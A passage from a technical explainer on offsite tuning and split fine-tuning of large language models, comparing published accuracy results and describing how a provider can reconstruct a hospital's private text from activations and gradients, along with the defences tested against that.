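Quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision, and magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, are more familiar ways to shrink a model than dropping layers. Both normally aim to preserve what the model can do, which is a drawback here. When Xiao and colleagues used these methods to compress the middle layers, they found no significant performance gap between the tuned emulator and the plug-in model, so these emulators failed the second condition.

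More severe compression doesn't necessarily create a gap between the user's performance and the provider's. In the ScaleOT paper, Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to performance falling on both sides. A plausible reason is that quantization adds a small error to every weight, so by the time the emulator's answers are bad, its gradients are bad too. Dropping layers removes whole steps of the calculation but leaves the rest intact, so the emulator loses knowledge while the gradients that pass through it can still be useful.

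Later methods keep the basic procedure and look for better ways to separate these two effects.

### Choosing layers by similarity

Even spacing treats all the middle layers as equally important. Zhang and colleagues measured how much they really differ, using a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). They ran 512 text samples through a model and recorded each layer's output. If S_i is a table of layer i's outputs, with one row per sample and each column shifted to average zero, the similarity of layers i and j is

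CKA(i, j) = ‖S_iᵀS_j‖² / (‖S_iᵀS_i‖ × ‖S_jᵀS_j‖)

where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 when the two layers represent the samples in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 when their outputs are unrelated.

Neighbouring layers were very similar, and in larger models they formed distinct blocks. On a set of science questions, the 13-billion-weight version of OPT had one block from about layer 5 to 20 and another from about layer 25 to 40. Smaller versions had no clear blocks on the same questions.

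CRaSh, short for clustering, removing and sharing, uses this pattern to build an emulator:

1. Each middle layer starts as its own cluster. The provider repeatedly merges the two most similar neighbouring clusters until it has the number it wants.
2. It keeps the layer at the centre of each cluster and removes the others.
3. The user runs each kept layer again in place of the removed layers from its cluster. This restores the model's original depth without adding any weights.

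The provider needs some text to measure similarity, but it doesn't have to be the user's. Zhang and colleagues used public datasets of the same general type as the target task, so the hospital's provider could use published medical questions. CRaSh also spreads the four trainable layers evenly among the kept layers instead of putting them at the two ends.

The third step is optional, and the hospital could test the emulator with and without the repeated layers to decide whether to use it. However, sharing seems to account for most of the benefit. With evenly spread trainable layers, Zhang and colleagues' results for OPT-1.3B average 46.7% over eight tasks for plain layer-dropping with even spacing, 46.2% for clustering without sharing, and 48.4% for the complete method.

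Fan and colleagues use a simpler test in FedProxy. They compare the activations entering and leaving each layer and keep the layers that change them most. Their score for layer i is

BI_i = 1 − average cosine similarity between its input and output

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a layer that barely changes the direction of its input has a similarity close to 1 and a score close to 0, and is removed first.

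FedProxy also drops the division between adapters and a frozen emulator, so the user trains every layer it receives. Fan and colleagues argue that training only a few layers limits how much the model can learn.

### Learning which layers matter

ScaleOT finds the important layers by trial and error. Yao and colleagues give each layer i an importance score s_i and train a small substitute for it, called a harmonizer. The harmonizer is a two-step network with a narrow middle and far fewer weights than the layer it replaces. The original model stays frozen throughout.

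To propose a shortened model, the program draws a random number for each layer between 0 and σ(s_i), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts any score to a value between 0 and 1. Layers with higher scores therefore tend to get higher numbers. The program keeps the half of the layers with the highest numbers and replaces the rest with harmonizers. It does this separately within four groups of neighbouring layers, because replacing many consecutive layers early on can make training collapse.

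Two kinds of learning then alternate. In one, the program trains the harmonizers in a proposed model by ordinary gradient descent on next-token prediction. The other is reinforcement learning on the importance scores. The program proposes three shortened models, measures their losses L₁, L₂ and L₃ on held-back text, and gives model j the reward

r_j = e^(−L_j) − (e^(−L₁) + e^(−L₂) + e^(−L₃))/3

With losses of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, the rewards are about 0.023, −0.001 and −0.022. Each original layer that model j kept then has its score changed:

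s_i ← s_i + r_j × σ(s_i) × (1 − σ(s_i))

If a layer with a score of 0 appeared in the best of these models, its score rises by 0.023 × 0.25, or about 0.006. Over many rounds, layers that regularly appear in the better models end up with the highest scores. The rankings differed considerably between OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, although the first layer was important in both.

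The provider uses the scores to assemble the emulator. By default, it makes the most important layer in each of the four groups trainable and replaces the least important quarter of all layers with harmonizers. For a 32-layer model such as OPT-6.7B, this gives 4 trainable layers, 8 harmonizers and 20 original layers that stay frozen.

At this point the emulator may be too good, so the provider weakens the 20 frozen layers by rank reduction. Any weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple pieces,

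W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

in which each piece is a column of numbers u_k times a row of numbers v_kᵀ, and σ_k (an ordinary number here, not the function above) is the strength of the piece. This is the singular value decomposition. Keeping only the strongest pieces gives the closest possible matrix of that rank.

ScaleOT reduces the matrices in the attention part of each layer, which mixes information between tokens, but not those in the feed-forward part, which then transforms each token separately. In Yao and colleagues' tests, reducing the feed-forward matrices quickly damaged both the tuned emulator and the plug-in model. Reducing the attention matrices damaged the emulator quickly but the plug-in model slowly, which is what the provider wants. They attribute the difference to feed-forward matrices being inherently high-rank, with little redundancy.

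### Scoring compression by its effect on gradients

ScaleOT found this difference by experiment. With GradOT, Yao and colleagues try to calculate in advance which parts of a matrix the provider can remove to make the emulator worse without spoiling its gradients.

Those goals are compatible because adding a constant to a function raises its value everywhere without changing its slope. In *LLEOT*, Zhong, Liang and colleagues (2026) aim for this kind of fixed gap between the emulator's loss and the full model's.

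GradOT starts with a single weight w in the frozen middle. Compression changes it to w + δ. If the provider removes the weight altogether, then δ = −w. Let ℓ(w) be the model's loss, g its slope at w (the gradient), and h the rate at which that slope changes (the curvature). For a small δ, standard calculus gives two approximations:

- new loss ≈ ℓ(w) + gδ
- new gradient ≈ g + hδ

So compression raises the loss by about gδ and changes the gradient by about hδ. The provider wants the first to be large and the second to be close to zero in either direction. One score combines them, and lower is better:

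score(δ) = |hδ| − λgδ

The number λ sets how much the provider values a worse emulator compared with accurate gradients. Here are two weights that the provider might remove, with λ = 1:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value, w | −2 | 2 |
| Change if removed, δ | 2 | −2 |
| Gradient, g | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Curvature, h | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Change in gradient, \|hδ\| | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rise in loss, gδ | 0.6 | −0.6 |
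| Score | −0.4 | 1.6 |

The provider should remove weight A, because this makes the emulator worse and barely changes the gradient. Removing weight B would distort the gradient and, according to the approximation, slightly improve the emulator. Both weights have a size of 2, so magnitude pruning would rank them equally.

For a whole weight matrix, the score becomes

GCS(δᵢ) = ‖Hᵢδᵢ‖₁ − λ(gᵢ · δᵢ)

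where δᵢ lists the changes to all the weights in matrix i, gᵢ lists their gradients, and Hᵢ is a table of curvatures that records how a change in each weight affects the gradient of every other weight in the matrix. The symbol ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of absolute values, and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. GCS stands for gradient-preserving compression score.

The curvature table is far too big to compute exactly. A matrix with 2,048 rows and columns has about 4.2 million weights, so its table would have about 18 trillion entries. Yao and colleagues approximate the table using only the activations entering the layer and the loss gradients at its output. They collect these and gᵢ from 1,500 public examples, which they only have to do once for each model.

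They then compress the two parts of each frozen layer differently. For attention, they divide each matrix into the same kind of pieces as ScaleOT does, but remove the pieces whose removal scores lowest rather than the weakest ones. At their setting for OPT-1.3B, a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix keeps 409 of its 2,048 pieces, which take up 40% of the original space. In the feed-forward part, they keep 70% of the channels and remove the rest. A channel is an intermediate number that the layer computes, together with all the weights leading into and out of it. The emulator has all 24 layers, but its frozen middle has about 60% of the original weights.

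Raising λ lowers the scores of both the emulator and the plug-in model. With λ = 0 for the feed-forward part, the tuned emulator scored 29.6% on OpenBookQA and the plug-in model scored 33.0%. At the default of 100, the scores were 27.0% and 30.8%. At 1,000, they fell to 24.6% and 26.4%, so this setting weakened the provider's own product as well as the user's copy.

The derivation also has some gaps. The approximations assume small changes, but removing most of a matrix's pieces is not a small change, so Yao and colleagues always keep the strongest 5%. They also score each piece separately, although the effects of removing several pieces may interact. The largest gap is that GradOT measures how compressing a matrix in a middle layer changes that matrix's own gradient, but the hospital trains the adapters, so the adapters' gradients are the ones that need to be preserved. Yao and colleagues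 argue that preserving gradients layer by layer will also preserve those of the adapters, because the chain rule of calculus links them. This is a reasonable working assumption, but they don't prove it.

In their own comparison, using the score had mixed results. On OpenBookQA, compressing attention without the score lowered the plug-in model's accuracy from 30.8% to 30.0% and eliminated its 3.8-point lead over the tuned emulator. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, the plug-in model did better without the score (28.9% compared with 27.6%), and its lead was also slightly larger.

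## How much quality does offsite tuning lose?

Published results range from almost no loss to the loss of nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning. They can be compared by the share of gain recovered, which is a method's improvement over the untuned model divided by the improvement from full fine-tuning. A score of 0% means the hospital's tuned model is no better than the untuned one, while 100% means it is as good as if the hospital had shared its records for full fine-tuning.

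### Results on small models

The favourable results come mainly from OPT-1.3B. Xiao and colleagues tested it on eight question sets, most of them multiple-choice, and the CRaSh, ScaleOT and GradOT papers used the same eight.

| OPT-1.3B | Average accuracy | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 42.5% | 0% |
| Offsite tuning, emulator not distilled | 46.5% | 54% |
| CRaSh | 48.4% | 79% |
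| Offsite tuning, emulator distilled | 49.0% | 88% |
| GradOT | 49.8% | 99% |
| ScaleOT | 49.9% | 101% |
| Full fine-tuning | 49.9% | 100% |

On GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights, the original method with distillation recovered 80% of the gain and ScaleOT recovered 93%.

These shares are probably too high, because the full fine-tuning scores look weak. Xiao and colleagues' plug-in model beat the fully fine-tuned model on four of the eight sets. On RACE, a set of reading questions from school exams, even the tuned emulator, with half the layers, scored 38.6% to the fully fine-tuned model's 37.0%. Yao and colleagues found that ScaleOT without its rank-reduction step averaged 50.3%, or 106% of the gain. They suggest that training only the most important layers helps a model converge. But a badly tuned baseline would produce the same pattern, and the three later papers all reuse the 2023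 baseline scores instead of running full fine-tuning again, so any weakness in that run inflates the share for every method in the table.

The average also depends heavily on one question set, WebQuestions, where the model has to produce a short answer rather than choose one. Full fine-tuning raised OPT-1.3B's accuracy there from 4.6% to 31.2%, which accounts for 45% of the total gain over the eight sets. Part of this is probably the model learning what form of answer the test expects. LLaMA-7B, a stronger model, scored 0.0% on WebQuestions before tuning and 38.3% after GradOT, though it probably knew some of the answers beforehand. Without WebQuestions, the distilled version of offsite tuning does slightly better, at 94% of the gain, while the undistilled version drops from 54% to 46%.

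Xiao and colleagues also tried offsite tuning on two image models with about a billion weights each. On six image datasets, the plug-in models never scored more than 1.4 points below full fine-tuning. There are no scores for the untuned models, so we cannot tell how much of the gain from fine-tuning this gap represents.

### Larger models without a baseline

The same problem affects the early results on larger language models. Xiao and colleagues give no full fine-tuning scores for their two models of around 7 billion weights, and the CRaSh, ScaleOT and GradOT papers give none at this size either. On OPT-6.7B, the untuned model averaged 48.4%, undistilled offsite tuning 53.0%, and the three later methods between 55.3% and 55.5%. All four methods improved on the untuned model, but full fine-tuning could have scored 56% or 65%, so we can't tell how much quality they lost.

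Zhang and colleagues report that CRaSh performs comparably to full fine-tuning on OPT-6.7B when the emulator keeps 50–60% of the layers. They also found that tuning with a six-layer emulator, four of whose layers were trainable, improved the full 32-layer model. Without the full fine-tuning scores, we can't calculate what share of full fine-tuning's improvement CRaSh keeps in either case.

The published comparison for LLaMA-7B seems to contain a copying error. Zhang and colleagues reported a SciQ score of 93.5% for the original method, but the ScaleOT and GradOT papers list 83.5%, with the other seven scores unchanged. Using 93.5% reduces GradOT's average lead over the original method from about 4 points to about 3.

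Yao and colleagues also ran GradOT on LLaMA-13B, using four of the eight sets. GradOT raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 43.9% to 50.1%, whereas undistilled offsite tuning left it at 43.8%. This suggests that the choice of emulator still matters at 13 billion weights, but Yao and colleagues again report no full fine-tuning score.

### A comparison with full fine-tuning

In their 2026 FedProxy study, Fan and colleagues supplied the missing baseline, which is fine-tuning with full access to the model. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct on all the training data at once, using LoRA on every layer, and tested offsite tuning on the same tasks. On question answering, full-access tuning raised LLaMA2-7B's score from 46.0% to 65.9%. Offsite tuning reached only 48.2%, even though the compression removed just 30% of the model.

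They also tested two versions of offsite tuning for several users with related data, such as hospitals that each have their own letters. *FederatedScope-LLM* (Kuang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) introduced FedOT. Every hospital receives the same adapter and emulator, trains the adapter on its own letters and returns the trained adapter. The provider combines the adapters, sends the combined adapter to the hospitals and repeats the process.

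*FedBiOT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) moves all the trainable layers to the output end of the model, on the grounds that early layers learn general features and late layers learn specific ones. It also has the provider keep distilling the emulator while the hospitals train. The provider can distil only on public text, which may look nothing like a discharge letter. Wu and colleagues therefore treat training as two linked optimisation problems, in which the provider fits the emulator to the full model on public data and the hospitals fit the adapter to their private data.

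These are the shares of the gain that each method recovered in Fan and colleagues' tests at 30% compression:

| | LLaMA2-7B, questions | LLaMA2-7B, GLUE | Mistral-7B, questions | Mistral-7B, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite tuning | 11% | 5% | 26% | 38% |
| FedOT | 11% | 12% | 41% | 41% |
| FedBiOT | 2% | 35% | 16% | 24% |
| FedProxy | 84% | 95% | 79% | 91% |

At 50% compression, standard offsite tuning recovered between 1% and 13%, and FedProxy between 65% and 76%.

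Fan and colleagues report that FedProxy at 50% compression reached 90.1% of full-access performance on the questions used to test LLaMA2-7B. They divided FedProxy's accuracy by the accuracy of full-access tuning, a generous measure because the untuned model already reaches 70% by the same calculation. FedProxy achieved 67% of the accuracy gain that full-access tuning produced.

The FedBiOT paper also conflicts with later tests of its method. Wu and colleagues reported better final accuracy than earlier methods on code, maths and question answering with LLaMA-2, but in Fan and colleagues' tests, FedBiOT was the weakest method on question answering for both models. Each paper found that its own method did best, which is a reason to look closely at how it ran the competing methods.

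### Why the results differ

Fan and colleagues attribute the low scores to adapters having too little capacity, since standard offsite tuning trains only four layers. This is hard to reconcile with the OPT-1.3B results, where the adapters also had four layers. In the ScaleOT experiments, doubling the number of adapter layers to eight brought no significant improvement.

SST-2, one of the GLUE tasks, involves classifying sentences as positive or negative. With LLaMA2-7B at 30% compression, standard offsite tuning scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing, while FedBiOT scored 90.0%, close to the 96.3% from full-access tuning. Both methods trained four layers, so four layers were enough to learn most of this task.

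Fan and colleagues tested capacity more directly by letting users train the whole emulator as well as the adapter. On LLaMA2-7B at 50% compression, this raised FedOT's share from 8% to 14% on the questions and lowered it from 10% to 8% on GLUE. They conclude that the problem is the division between adapter and emulator, not the number of trained weights. But they don't say whether the trained emulator layers went back into the full model. If only the adapters did, much of the users' training was discarded.

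Offsite tuning may have done worse on LLaMA2-7B partly because the model had more to learn, but that can't be the whole explanation. Full-access tuning improved LLaMA2-7B by 20 points on the questions, compared with 7 points for OPT-1.3B in the earlier tests. About 60% of the improvement came from CommonsenseQA, where full-access tuning raised accuracy from 30.8% to 78.3% and offsite tuning reached only 32.2%. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, started at 68.1% on CommonsenseQA, so LLaMA2-7B may mostly have been learning how to answer. However, Mistral-7B had only 9 points to gain across the four question sets, and offsite tuning still recovered just 26% of them.

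The lack of distillation explains more of the loss. Fan and colleagues mention no distillation for their standard offsite-tuning baseline, and the original paper, by Xiao and colleagues, also reported worse results without it. When Xiao and colleagues tuned GPT2-XL on Wikipedia text, full fine-tuning reduced perplexity from 20.44 to 13.58. Offsite tuning reduced it to 14.94 with a distilled emulator, which is 80% of the improvement, but only to 19.69 without distillation, or 11%. The difference was smaller for OPT-1.3B, where offsite tuning achieved 97% of the improvement with distillation and 89% without.

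The OPT-1.3B tests and Fan and colleagues' tests share three question sets: OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Combining the gains on those three removes most of the disagreement.

| Method and model | Share of gain on the three common sets |
|---|---|
| Distilled offsite tuning, OPT-1.3B | 75% |
| Undistilled offsite tuning, OPT-1.3B | 23% |
| Offsite tuning in Fan and colleagues' tests, LLaMA2-7B, 30% compression | 23% |
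| Offsite tuning in Fan and colleagues' tests, LLaMA2-7B, 50% compression | 12% |
| GradOT, OPT-1.3B | 96% |

The exact match at 23% is a coincidence, since the models differ and the OPT-1.3B emulator left out half the layers. But the broad agreement suggests that the two groups measured much the same thing and that an emulator made only by dropping layers loses most of the gain on these tasks. GradOT's score shows that this loss can be reduced without distillation, at least on a small model. Fan and colleagues cite CRaSh, ScaleOT and GradOT but didn't test them, so their comparison leaves out the strongest versions of offsite tuning.

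They may also have undertrained the versions they did test. They used a single learning rate for every method, whereas Xiao and colleagues tried five and kept the best. A rate that suits LoRA on all 32 layers may be too low for LoRA on four. The scores were also unstable. FedOT's accuracy on SST-2 was 64.7% when four users each had part of that dataset, but 82.8% when one user had all of it and seven others were training on different tasks, even though the second arrangement should be harder. Dividing the data is unlikely to be the main problem, because in the *FederatedScope-LLM* experiments it lowered scores by at most 0.6 points when every participant had LLaMA-7B's full weights.

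Lin and colleagues ran a second test with a proper baseline in their work on EMLoC. They tested InternVL2.5-8B, a model that answers questions about images, on seven sets of questions. LoRA on the full model raised average accuracy from 70.3% to 74.3%. Undistilled offsite tuning, with the emulator setup at about half the model's size, reached 70.8%, or 12% of LoRA's gain. Each method had about 19 million trainable weights, so offsite tuning had no fewer than LoRA. Like Fan and colleagues, though, Lin and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and used one learning rate throughout.

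Two groups have found that plain layer-dropping performs badly on models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the original paper's undistilled results are consistent with this. It is still unclear whether GradOT or ScaleOT would do much better at that size. One way to find out would be to run both on LLaMA2-7B with several learning rates and compare them with a new full fine-tuning run.

### Training the whole compressed model

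In FedProxy, users train LoRA matrices on every layer they receive instead of training a small adapter. The provider combines their changes before copying the layers back into the full model. At 50% compression, users train 16 of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers instead of four.

Much of the FedProxy paper concerns how to combine changes from users with different tasks. For each weight, the provider computes a conflict score from the direction in which each of the K users moved it:

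C = 1 − |number of increases − number of decreases| / K

If six of eight users increased a weight and two decreased it, its conflict score C is 1 − 4/8, or 0.5. The next round of training penalises changes to weights with high conflict scores more heavily. When merging, the provider averages only the changes in the dominant direction, and leaves the weight unchanged if neither direction clearly dominates.

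This machinery isn't the main reason for FedProxy's success. In a test with eight users and eight different tasks, the full method recovered 71% of LLaMA2-7B's gain on the questions and 73% on GLUE, while ordinary averaging recovered 74% and 61%. Most of the improvement over FedOT must come from the choice of layers, from training more of them and copying them back, or from some combination, but Fan and colleagues didn't separate these effects.

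FedProxy also depends on the provider sharing a large part of the model. As compression increased, the share of the gain on LLaMA2-7B's questions fell slowly and then collapsed:

| Part of the model removed | Questions | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 95% |
| 50% | 67% | 76% |
| 70% | 3% | 35% |

This is a serious limitation for a provider that wants to disclose as little as possible. At 70% compression, users still receive nearly a third of the model, and question answering barely improves.

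### Correcting for the emulator

EMLoC's emulator keeps every layer in compressed form, so the user can attach LoRA matrices anywhere in the model and correct them after training. On the seven sets of image questions, with an emulator about half the size of the full model, EMLoC recovered 71% of the gain and offsite tuning recovered 12%. With an emulator about a quarter of the full model's size, EMLoC recovered 39% and offsite tuning 13%.

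The correction contributed little. Lin and colleagues tested the smaller emulator with parts of the method switched on and off, using the three specialised sets, which cover medical images, web pages and knowledge of different cultures. Adding the correction to the otherwise complete method improved accuracy by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4 points. The way they compressed the matrices mattered more. They ran 64 examples from the user's task through the model and kept the parts of each matrix that best preserved its outputs on those examples. Without the correction, this improved accuracy over ordinary compression by 0.5, 4.6 and 1.1 points.

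Accuracy fell noticeably when Lin and colleagues removed the limit on the correction's size. They suspect that large corrections overwhelmed what the LoRA matrices had learned.

A provider with a secret model would need examples to make the same kind of emulator, but the hospital doesn't want to send any records. It could perhaps write 64 fictional cases, since accuracy stopped improving after 32 to 64 examples. GradOT also needed examples, and it worked better with public questions than with the actual task data. But none of these studies tested EMLoC's compression with substitute examples.

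### What the tests cover

Most of these tests are a poor guide to how well a model will write discharge letters. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. A letter contains hundreds of tokens, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. The Wikipedia tests are somewhat closer because they measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, but they supply the correct preceding words at every step, so the model's mistakes don't carry forward.

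The closest to a reasoning test with full results is Lin and colleagues' use of EMLoC on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. LLaMA2-13B improved from 24.3% to 29.8% on GSM8K, but only from 32.6% to 33.9% on MathQA, another set of maths problems. Neither test had a full fine-tuning baseline, and LLaMA2-13B is not a reasoning model in the current sense, meaning one trained to write out long chains of working before it answers.

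Lin and colleagues also tested two InternVL models well above 13 billion weights. They trained emulators of about 5 billion weights and tested the results on part of each specialised set. Average accuracy rose from 59.3% to 62.0% for the 26-billion-weight model and from 61.7% to 65.3% for the 38-billion-weight one, so an emulator less than a seventh of the model's size can still help. The models were too big for the researchers to tune directly, so we again don't know what share of direct tuning's gain the emulators captured. Yao and colleagues lacked the resources to try GradOT on a 70-billion-weight model.

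ScaleOT uses reinforcement learning to score the layers, but none of these experiments used it for fine-tuning. That could be harder to do through an emulator, because the hospital's grader would score the emulator's letters, and the emulator makes different mistakes from the full model. If the emulator were too weak to write any acceptable letters, they might all get the same low score, leaving no differences to train on.

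The language models in these tests were also all dense, meaning that every weight is used to process every token. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks and a small router selects a few for each token. Changing the adapter or compressing earlier layers could alter those selections, so the full model might process the hospital's text with different blocks from the ones the emulator used in training. The results for dense models don't show how much this would reduce quality.

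A provider could measure the loss on its own model before offering the service. It has the full weights, so it could tune one copy directly and another through an emulator, both on public medical text, and compare the results. This would give the hospital a better estimate than the published averages.

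## How does split fine-tuning work, and what does it reveal about the user's data?

Offsite tuning loses quality because the user trains against a stand-in for the provider's middle layers. Split fine-tuning uses the real layers, which stay on the provider's machines. But at every training step, the user, such as a hospital, has to send numbers computed from its records to the provider, who can usually reconstruct the text from them without further protection in place.

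### One training step

In the two-part split, the hospital holds the first few layers and the provider holds the rest. One step on the record "discharged on 5 mg of apixaban" goes like this:

1. The hospital runs the record through its layers. It sends the provider the resulting activations and the labels, meaning the correct answers.
2. The provider runs the remaining layers and compares the model's predictions with the labels to get the loss.
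3. It computes gradients backwards through its own layers, and can update them as it goes.
4. It sends the hospital the gradient of the loss for each activation it received. The hospital continues backwards through its own layers and updates them.

For a chest X-ray, the label might be the single word "pneumonia". When a language model trains on text, the label at each position is the next token:

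| Latest word the model has read | discharged | on | 5 | mg | of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | on | 5 | mg | of | apixaban |

The labels are the record shifted by one place, so a hospital that sends them reveals everything in the record except its first word. Liu and colleagues therefore consider it essential that the user itself computes the loss.

The U-shaped split makes this possible. The hospital holds the first layers A₁ and the last layers A₂, and the provider holds only the middle, E. For a version of Llama 2 with 32 layers, the hospital might hold two at each end and the provider the other 28. A step now has two round trips:

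1. The hospital computes a = A₁(x) from its text x and sends a to the provider.
2. The provider computes b = E(a) and sends b back.
3. The hospital runs A₂ on b, compares the predictions with its own labels and gets the loss ℓ.
4. It computes gradients backwards through A₂, updates those layers, and sends the provider the gradient of the loss for b.
5. The provider continues backwards through E and returns the gradient for a.
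6. The hospital finishes the calculation through A₁ and updates it.

When the finished model writes a letter, the hospital and the provider still exchange activations for every new token, but they no longer exchange gradients.

### What splitting does to accuracy

In principle, splitting costs no accuracy, as Gupta and Raskar showed. The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient for a as

∂ℓ/∂a = (∂b/∂a)ᵀ × ∂ℓ/∂b

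where ∂ℓ/∂b describes how the loss changes with b, and ∂b/∂a how b changes with a. The hospital can work out the first of these from A₂ and its labels. The provider can work out the second from E. Multiplying them gives exactly the gradient that a single machine with the whole model would compute. In the toy model used earlier for offsite tuning, where the emulator gave a gradient of −3.84, a split model would give the true value of −4.

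In practice, split fine-tuning can lose some accuracy because the provider chooses to freeze its middle layers, which saves computing and avoids the need for a separate set of middle layers for each customer. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using two classification tasks: identifying what a bank's customer wants and sorting requests to a digital assistant into 150 types. Training only the outer layers recovered between 80% and 101% of the gain from fine-tuning the whole model. The two Llama models lost almost nothing, while the largest model, Ministral-3-14B, recovered 86% on the banking task and 80% on the other.

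In Fan and colleagues' tests, offsite tuning on 7-billion-weight models recovered at most 38%. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the emulator does more damage than training only a few layers.

Accuracy can also suffer if the two sides round the numbers they exchange, usually to reduce traffic. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SplitLite* that a transformer's activations can span an extremely wide range, so crude rounding can ruin training. The effect also seems to depend on the model's size. *SplitCom* (2026) reports that rounding to 8 bits, or 256 levels, had a negligible effect on the text that GPT-2 XL produced but significantly damaged the output of GPT-2 Small.

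Li and colleagues avoid most of the accuracy loss from compression by sending only the change in each record's activations and gradients since the previous pass through the data. When the user trains with LoRA, these changes are small and have a simple structure, so they compress well. Accuracy matched or beat uncompressed split training in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, and was 0.3 points lower in the other. The method reduces traffic but offers no obvious privacy benefit, because the provider reconstructs close copies of the original activations.

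### Rebuilding text from activations

The provider may be able to recover the user's text from the activations, even though they look like meaningless lists of numbers, because it made the layers that produced them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different texts almost always lead to different activations. It also describes a way to reconstruct the text from the activations at every position, which the provider has here.

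The method works because the activation at each position depends only on the text up to that point. If the provider has already recovered "discharged on", it can try each token in the vocabulary as the next one, run the first layers, and see which token produces the activation that the hospital sent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes at most 50,000 attempts per position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that, in general, there is one correct answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

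Exact matching requires an exact copy of the hospital's first layers, and the provider has only the version it sent out before training. This turns out to be a small obstacle. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, found that fine-tuning leaves those layers close enough to the originals for an attack to work. Their attack, BiSR, has three parts:

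- The provider runs public text through the original first layers and trains a small decoder to turn the activations back into text. It then applies the decoder to the hospital's activations.
- It improves the draft by adjusting its guess at the input until the original first layers give activations similar to the ones it received.
- It also uses the gradients that the hospital sends back from the last layers, which carry information about the labels.

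The gradients reveal which token is correct. For a language model's loss, the gradient for the model's scores is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability, so only that token's entry is negative. For example, if the model gives "tablet", "tab" and "pill" probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and the record contains "tab", the gradient is (0.665, −0.755, 0.090).

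The hospital sends only the result of passing this list backwards through A₂. But the provider knows b and the original A₂, so it can guess the labels, compute the gradient they would produce, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the one the hospital sent. Since the labels are the text, the provider can combine this evidence with what it learned from the activations. Keeping the labels at the hospital therefore removes the easiest leak, but the gradients still reveal information about the text.

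Chen, Qin and colleagues measured success with ROUGE-L, which compares two texts by their longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If it has L words, and the texts have m and n words, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

usually multiplied by 100. A perfect copy scores 100. On three models and five sets of text, BiSR scored between 87 and 100.

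The decoder could recover private details it hadn't seen in training. In one test, Chen, Qin and colleagues trained it on news articles with names, dates and similar details replaced by other plausible ones, and it still scored 96 on the real details. Training the user's layers on other data first didn't protect the user's data either. BiSR scored 95 after 24,000 steps of this training and 93 without it. Splitting the model deeper generally made the decoder less accurate, but that requires the provider to hand over more of its layers.

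### The GuardedTuning experiments

Shi and colleagues tested BiSR against ordinary split tuning and three protected designs, which they call GuardedTuning. The designs combine two defences.

The first is decorrelation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × dCor(embeddings, activations)

The embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before any layer processes them. The distance correlation, dCor, is high when inputs that are far apart also have activations that are far apart, and zero when inputs and activations are unrelated. The penalty trains A₁ to produce activations that resemble the input less. Shi and colleagues set λ to 5.

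The penalty needs time to take effect, so it can't protect the first records that pass through the model. Shi and colleagues therefore add quantization. The sender leaves the largest 1% of values alone and rounds every other value v to one of 256 levels:

q = round(255 × (v − min) / (P₉₉ − min))

where min is the smallest value and P₉₉ is the value that 99% of them don't exceed. The rounding acts as a kind of noise.

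The online design is a U-shaped split with both defences. The gradient-free design trains only the last layers, so the hospital sends no gradients, and its only defence is quantization. The offline design is the variant of offsite tuning in which the user keeps the trained outer layers. It adds decorrelation to protect the activations the user sends when using the model.

The table gives averages over four question sets. The last two columns show ROUGE-L scores for the rebuilt text, with OPT-1.3B first and OPT-6.7B second.

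| Design | Accuracy, OPT-1.3B | Accuracy, OPT-6.7B | Training text rebuilt | Text rebuilt during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 39.1% | 44.6% | – | – |
| Split tuning, no defence | 49.8% | 53.8% | 90 / 89 | 87 / 87 |
| Offsite tuning | 47.6% | 52.4% | Not sent | 100 / 100 |
| Online | 49.3% | 52.8% | 36 / 40 | 27 / 32 |
| Gradient-free | 46.5% | 51.5% | 31 / 37 | 27 / 36 |
| Offline | 47.2% | 51.9% | Not sent | 27 / 30 |

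On individual question sets, the attack scored 85 to 94 at recovering training text from undefended split tuning, and no higher than 47 when the defences were used.

The online design's accuracy was within 1.5 points of ordinary split tuning in seven of eight comparisons. The gradient-free design lost 2 points or more in seven of eight, which doesn't fit Shi and colleagues' description of the loss as under 1.5% in almost all cases. The offline design lost 0.9 to 3.8 points compared with split tuning, mostly because of the emulator. Its accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary offsite tuning, and it greatly reduced exposure during use.

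The split-tuning baseline for OPT-1.3B may come from the full fine-tuning results that Xiao and colleagues published in 2023. The scores on OpenBookQA and WebQuestions, 31.4% and 31.2%, are identical. Reusing them would be defensible because split training is mathematically equivalent to full fine-tuning, but it wouldn't test that equivalence. For OPT-6.7B, Shi and colleagues froze the middle layers in both the ordinary and the online split, and they give no full fine-tuning score.

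### Is a score under 50 safe?

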